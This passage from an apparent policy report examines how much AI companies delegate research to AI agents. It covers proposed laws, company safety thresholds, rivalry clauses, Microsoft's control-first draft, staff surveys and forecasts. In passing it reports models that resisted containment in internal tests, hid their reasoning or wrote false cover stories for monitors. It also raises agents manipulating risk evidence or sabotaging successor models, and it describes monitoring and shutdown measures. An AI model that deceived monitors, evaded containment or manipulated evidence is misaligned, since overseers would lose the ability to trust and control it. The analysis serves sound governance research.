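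Representative George Whitesides's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring how much research developers delegate to AI. Federal evaluators could ask a developer how much of the research behind a new model AI had carried out, and how much of that work no person had reviewed. The sponsors argue in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides) that the government has no reliable way to track how quickly this use of AI is growing. But the questions would apply only to developers that sign an agreement to have their models tested before release, and a company could avoid them by declining to sign. The bill contains no fines and no limits on agents.

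### California's proposed cap

California may go further. In November 2026, a state report recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training and development, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. It also recommended transparency about automated AI R&D and a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to pass these measures, and Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it on them from January.

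A cap could limit research autonomy directly, but its effect would depend on how the law defined recursive self-improvement. The governor's office describes it as an AI model designing its successor "without human input". If the law used those words, a company could let agents do almost all the research and stay under the cap by having one person approve each new model. To prevent this, legislators would have to specify how much people must contribute, perhaps by requiring approvers to catch a minimum share of flaws planted to test them.

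## Company policies and the behaviour of rivals

No law yet limits how much research a company may give its agents, so the main written limits are in companies' own policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research or takes it over. A company whose AI reaches a threshold mostly has to improve its security, monitoring and reporting, and can usually keep delegating research. Each policy also lets the company do less of this if rivals are careless.

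### When the policies apply

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two tests for automated R&D. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is whether progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, compared with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The second test also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the increase and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further.

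Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, so a year at double speed multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still called it the foundation of its approach when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The table compares the *Preparedness Framework*'s highest threshold for self-improvement, "Critical", with Anthropic's threshold and those in the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

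| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("Critical") | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Twice the pace without AI | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Substantially faster than in the past |
| Automation | Models could replace all research staff | A superhuman research agent | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI |
| Main consequence | Security projects, full logs, alignment tests and public reports | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety argument that covers large-scale internal use |

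A company whose agents had tripled its pace would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but would not have met OpenAI's test of speed. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, "High", for models that help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, but a model that reaches it mainly triggers a requirement for better security.

None of these thresholds measures how much of the work people check. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that its speed test would not be met if progress were much faster than it would be without AI but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. Google DeepMind described a similar situation in October, with AI writing most of its production code while its models improved at a steady rate. Under Anthropic's rule, a company in that position could delegate nearly all its research without crossing the threshold, as long as it still needed a few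 of its researchers. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that, but a misaligned agent could sabotage its successor whether progress was fast or slow.

The policy does cover this danger separately, with a threshold for AI systems that have enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage inside an AI company. Once its models reach that threshold, Anthropic promises to report on their capabilities and tendencies, and on its own monitoring.

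### What stays with people

After crossing the automated-R&D threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for misconduct by employees or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of Claude's alignment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these plans as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap, but Anthropic's policy calls such goals public targets rather than "hard commitments". The plans don't require Anthropic to use fewer agents, and better logs and AI monitors would make it easier to run more.

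Anthropic's policy requires its regular risk reports to cover any internal model that the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The policy therefore requires disclosure of work at AL5, the top of the automation scale, but does not prohibit it.

People still make the formal decisions about risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development may continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. At OpenAI, an advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. But Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which decisions the companies would reserve for people no matter how capable their agents became.

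Formal authority may give people little control if AI agents prepare the evidence they rely on. Anthropic warns in its policy that, by the time AI research is automated, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. It therefore recommends very high standards of proof, but as a recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers don't.

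OpenAI's newer documents mostly concern containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers isolated research environments, alignment tests and close monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models offline, stops the work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than the two and a half hours OpenAI once needed to stop an agent after a person had begun reviewing its behaviour, but the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide to give the order.

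OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still writing the rules for this. The rules could give people a regular opportunity to stop a run, though agents might well end up writing the documents.

### Anthropic crosses its threshold

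Anthropic was the first to test its policy in practice. In an amended stock-market filing on 2 November 2026, it told investors that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for faster progress. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic also said in the filing that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research. The company had not specified which decisions.

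On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions of the filing. Anthropic based its judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements can both be true because the safety report covers a single model, while the announcement concerns the company's pace.

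Letting expectations count makes sense, because faster progress shows up in a company's benchmark scores only after the research is done. Anthropic admitted in the filings that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecast behind it. Zinner notes that forecasts for future models are on METR's list of material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions.

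Little seems to have changed straight away. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more reports, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom. Anthropic's shares began trading nine days later. The policy did not require a pause, so Anthropic broke no promise, but the case shows how much delegation a company can allow after crossing its own warning threshold.

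Some of the policy's stricter duties may not apply yet, because they apply only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. For example, if the public version of a risk report covering such a model leaves out important evidence, Anthropic must get an outside review of the report. Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold as a company but has no such model.

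### Promises that depend on rivals

According to the current version of Anthropic's policy, the company was committed until February 2026 to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. This slightly overstates the commitment, since a footnote in the 2025 text let the company consider weaker safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. The February rewrite went much further by separating what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

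Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic changed its policy because of competition before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and continuing.

What remains is a set of commitments that depend on Anthropic's position in the race:

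| Situation once a highly capable model exists or is close | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival at the same level can make such a case | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| The race is close and some rivals are careless | No commitment to delay |

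The last row describes the situation people have in mind when they worry about a race. The first row resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it leaves that decision to its own discretion. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

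OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must publicly announce that it is doing so, judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. A company could meet that last condition by being only slightly safer than the most reckless developer. Google DeepMind also warned in February 2025 that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

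These clauses weaken earlier promises to halt development under certain conditions. METR's 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists such conditions among the features that companies' policies shared. A defender of the new clauses could reply that a promise to stop while rivals continued was never credible, and that investors and governments are better off knowing what a company will do. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and outside reviews in 2026. But it has revised the policy four times since the February rewrite and changed its automated-R&D threshold in two of those revisions. The board can approve such changes without outside agreement, so even the remaining commitments depend on the company's willingness to keep them.

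### Microsoft's alternative

Microsoft has instead drafted rules for how its models must behave whatever their abilities. The draft, described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in THE Journal, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around a rule.

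In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. An authorized person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Companies already restrict what trusted employees can do. For example, even an honest accountant may need a second signature on a large payment. Under this approach, companies would limit research agents' access to training data and safety tests without waiting for proof that the agents are misaligned.

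A company could follow both proposals and still run thousands of agents, because the proposals would limit the damage an agent can do more than the amount of research it does. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. It also doesn't make any of the strongest models, so its willingness to put control first is weak evidence of what a leading company would give up.

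### Goals and secrets

The leading companies are trying to automate more research while they write safety policies. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the main difficulty is getting there "in a way that keeps people a part" of the process. A public deadline makes it harder for OpenAI to slow down, though the company could miss the deadline without breaking any safety promise.

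Anthropic's plans depend on automation too. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic is telling investors it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement. Anthropic's remark about a "durable lead" comes from a May 2026 paper on global AI leadership, so it may refer to one country's lead over another rather than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. The prospectus is therefore better evidence that Anthropic itself feels competitive pressure.

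Anthropic warned in the same filing that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Zinner quotes another warning, that the company "may lose visibility" into processes that people can no longer understand or control. These warnings show that Anthropic expects to keep automating despite knowing the danger. They are not forecasts, because securities law gives companies a reason to list risks thoroughly.

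Rivalry also affects what companies disclose, as with the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Anthropic's policy lists protecting intellectual property among its reasons for redacting risk reports. A record of what research AI agents do well, and how they do it, would be as valuable to a competitor as to someone checking whether the company had delegated too much. However, OpenAI published the history of one sensitive measure, its models' ability to predict text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted article, reports that the company wanted to help establish a common measure of progress.

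### Calls to slow down together

The same companies, or their staff, have asked for a slower race. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Pistillo and colleagues cite both the essay and the accord as signs of interest in placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. But they include the accord among the texts that largely fail to require companies to disclose how much research they have delegated to AI.

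OpenAI now supports pacing as well. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by AI companies together with government measures that "shift incentives". A later post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold.

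Nearly all these proposals need more than one company to take part. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" because the main effect would be to change which company was ahead. Mowshowitz similarly reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but wants everything else to apply across the industry.

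A company that felt able to slow down alone would have less need to ask others to join it. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and one of them values the outcomes as follows:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

This company would like both companies to slow down, but its worst outcome is slowing down alone. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. It should therefore slow down only if *p* is above two-thirds. A public appeal could help by convincing each company that the other is willing to slow down, and inspections could help even more.

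Suppose instead that racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 rather than 3, because the winner gets a lasting lead. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. This company would benefit from a joint slowdown, but only penalties would stop it from breaking the agreement. Anthropic recognises the temptation, writing that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

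Both kinds of company would sign an appeal for coordination, so we can't tell from the appeals which kind the signatories are. The appeals are evidence that the companies expect any one of them to lose ground to rivals if it slows down alone for long. This supports the view that competition drives delegation, at least where human involvement slows research down. But a company can slow down briefly on its own. OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer without a joint agreement, though it later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position.

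### How the appeals help the companies

A sceptic would say that the appeals are good for business. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause just as it was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion, though Anthropic's text asked only for the option of a pause. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies that warn about the power of their own technology also advertise it, and by proposing rules they can try to choose ones they already meet.

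Lansing (2026) argues in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that support for safety and regulation is part of Anthropic's brand. Lansing points out that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but supported the much weaker SB 53. Anthropic usually justifies building dangerous technology by saying that others would build it anyway and that it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. A conditional offer to pause fits this reasoning well, since the company can keep racing as long as somebody else does.

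A company may want a slower race for both safety and profit, so self-interest doesn't make the appeals insincere. The timing of the appeals doesn't prove much either, in a year when the leading companies were almost always about to release a model, meet a government or raise money. The employees' statement is harder to explain as marketing, though many of its signatories probably own shares in their companies. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, which would be odd if safety talk were only a way to impress investors.

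A company's motive affects delegation less than what it does while it waits for others to agree. It could publish now the conditions under which it would pause and a list of decisions it will never leave to agents. If the list covered only large training runs and releases, it would barely slow the company down and would reveal little to rivals.

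## What staff, researchers and forecasters expect

A company's behavior while it waits for its rivals depends partly on what its own people believe about agents. Journalists and researchers have mostly asked staff, academics and forecasters how useful agents are, or when they will be able to do research alone. They have rarely asked how much companies will let agents do.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

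Anthropic has repeatedly asked employees how much its models speed up their coding. The forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the answers rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. They accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that the trend is still informative unless the exaggeration has been growing.

This argument's weakness is that Anthropic's staff may have overestimated their early speed-up. The forecasters extrapolate the gain above no speed-up, which rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. Developers in METR's first trial also believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by as much, they had no real gain at the start, and nobody can calculate how often it has doubled since. The same proportional error would reduce the later fourfold speed-up to about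 2.7, which is still a large gain.

Anthropic has also surveyed staff on whether a model could replace a researcher. In its February 2026 risk report, it cited survey results to support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated R&D. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. Too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey, and its own research had shown that people answer such questions badly.

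If none of 15 surveyed employees thinks the model could replace a researcher, up to 18% of all staff could still think so, at 95% confidence. Counting a sixteenth person's blank answer as a "no" lowers that limit only to 17%, so a miscount like Anthropic's matters little. Poor calibration is a bigger problem, because surveying more people doesn't help if everyone misjudges in the same direction.

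METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because its own tests and the public record showed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. But it criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI would speed up research a lot before fully automating it. That criticism now looks justified, since METR later found a large speed-up at Anthropic while people were still involved in the research.

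### Complaints from OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI interviewed some of its researchers for its November report on research acceleration. The Rundown AI reports that they criticised AI agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, and on an average day more than two-thirds of them had at least four running at once at some point.

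When asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the interviewees said people had come up with them. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first main stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than agents at coming up with ideas.

Researchers have a reason to stress their own contribution, and OpenAI has a reason to stress its product's. "Helped generate" could also mean anything from proposing an idea to running the experiment that confirmed it. Still, people have kept delegating despite their complaints, and most respondents to OpenAI's survey would have given up colleagues to keep their agents. People may want to use an agent more, even if they don't trust its judgement, when they can easily discard its bad work.

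### Models that employees would not release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for monitors. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

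Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* show that concern is widespread, though it calls for a slower race and isn't about any particular model. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one departing employee's impression, but if it is right, the concern doesn't come from people who know too little about the models.

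Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. As with OpenAI's cancelled release, the models could still do research inside the company. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company promised to keep internal-only models away from AI research.

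Several of Mills's sources fear that executives will put profits before safety. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. These are among the few insider views on what companies will choose to do, and they support the view that competition will outweigh safety concerns.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the most detailed study of researchers' opinions. The team interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The team had invited 182 people, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

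Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. They disagreed more about how hard it would be. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject. One academic said anyone who raised it at a university risked looking like a crackpot. Sceptics replied that companies exaggerate to please investors, and some company researchers admitted that believers are more likely to join. The gap may therefore partly reflect who chooses to work where. The divide is also far from complete, since a year later the academics Geoffrey Hinton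 and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote a paper with Chan, Winter and colleagues on a possible intelligence explosion.

Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. OpenAI's researchers were still complaining about agents' judgement a year later, so this expectation has held up fairly well. However, Opus 5.5 has since beaten experts at choosing small experiments.

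One company researcher suggested watching for models to reach a time horizon of 40 hours, which was then perhaps five doublings away. Public models reached about that horizon on METR's tasks some 15 months later, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had removed people from its research.

Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 people with a clear opinion, ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected a public release and six gave a more complicated answer. In the paper's abstract, however, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. The abstract's wording is broader, which may explain some of the difference.

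Those who expected secrecy mostly mentioned the advantage over competitors and the shortage of chips, while those who expected release pointed to the need for revenue. One PhD student predicted that companies would keep their best model and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were doing something similar, selling very capable agents while keeping stronger ones for themselves.

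### Forecasts of automated researchers

METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* starts from the possibility that agents could match people on months-long research projects in under a decade. The AI Futures Project now expects it much sooner. It forecasts two milestones:

- Automated coder: a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
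- Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

The table gives the forecasts of two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The dates for the automated coder are medians, so each forecaster thought an earlier date as likely as a later one.

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
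|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Automated coder | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Some of these changes rest on judgement as much as on data. In April, for example, Kokotajlo moved the date for the automated coder to mid-2028, partly because Opus 4.6 seemed so impressive (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon assumed necessary for an automated coder from three years to one.

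The August update includes a simple model that shows how much depends on measuring speed-ups correctly. It assumes that the gain above no speed-up doubles at a constant rate, and that an automated coder arrives when AI makes coding 20 times faster. If the current speed-up is u and the gain doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The fourfold speed-up Anthropic's staff reported would bring the date forward to September 2027. A speed-up of 1.2, the top of the range Kokotajlo took from METR's second developer trial, would push it back to May 2029.

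The forecasters also disagreed widely, even though they used the same data. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range was June 2027 to October 2070, which allows for a slow handover.

The forecast changed suddenly in November, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under Kokotajlo's model, the chance of this happening by then had been less than 4%. They published quickly, warned of possible errors in the modelling, and could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong. Since one report changed the forecast this much, the next could reverse the change, especially as METR only guessed at AI's share of the speed-up. But the result is still evidence against the expectation that agents would make little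 difference.

One of their methods gives late 2027 for AL5 by extending the trend in Anthropic's automation levels, but that trend would stop before AL5 if Anthropic kept approving its agents' work.

### How well *AI 2027* has done

Kokotajlo and Lifland also co-wrote *AI 2027*, which made many predictions that people can now check. In February 2026, they found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026). They raised the figure to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August.

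The forecasters graded their own predictions, but did not use the most flattering method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised February's result to 75%. Some grades depend heavily on how they are calculated. METR's 80% time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace in the forecasters' original model, but only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

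| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI solves 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the middle of the year | The best score was 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | It reached about $20 billion |
| Coding agents make substantial changes by themselves, but are often unreliable | Mostly right, though few people gave them instructions through Slack or Teams, as predicted |

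*AI 2027* at first overestimated how much AI would speed up research. It predicted that AI would make OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster by early 2026. In one of their November calculations, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI was making overall progress 20% faster in May. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, AI was making algorithms improve only about 30% faster. By November, however, the estimated speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

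This is a good record for such a detailed forecast and a reason to take the group's dates seriously. But these predictions were mostly about benchmarks, money and usefulness. In the scenario, staff lose track of their agents' work in 2027, so it is too early to judge its assumptions about weak checking.

### What companies will allow

A company could reach both of the AI Futures Project's milestones without dismissing anyone. Each milestone compares a company that has only AI with one that has only people, while a real company can have both. The August forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Both sets are therefore forecasts of what agents will be able to do if companies don't hold back.

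Other statements combine what AI can do with what people let it do. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes an Anthropic paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that argues AI systems are approaching recursive self-improvement. The article explains recursive self-improvement as the point at which people lose meaningful oversight. But AI could become able to build its successor while people still controlled the process, or people could lose oversight of weaker agents well before then.

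Forecasters have put great effort into estimating when AI agents will be able to replace researchers, and very little into estimating whether companies would then let them work without human approval. The chance of a handover depends on both. Suppose there is a 70% chance that agents will be able to replace researchers by the end of 2027. If a company with such agents had a 30% chance of letting them work without human approval within a year, the chance of a handover by the end of 2028 through this route would be 21%. If that 30% were 90%, the chance of a handover would be 63%.

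Predictions about the second are mostly arguments without dates or probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control, while Redwood Research expects that refusing to defer to AIs will become uncompetitive. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues said that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

A survey could ask about this directly, for example by asking whether any leading company will let agents start a $10 million training run without a person's approval by the end of 2027. It could also ask employees whether their company has already allowed this. They would probably answer that more accurately than a question about how much faster AI makes them, because they would be reporting an event instead of estimating how long their work would have taken without AI.
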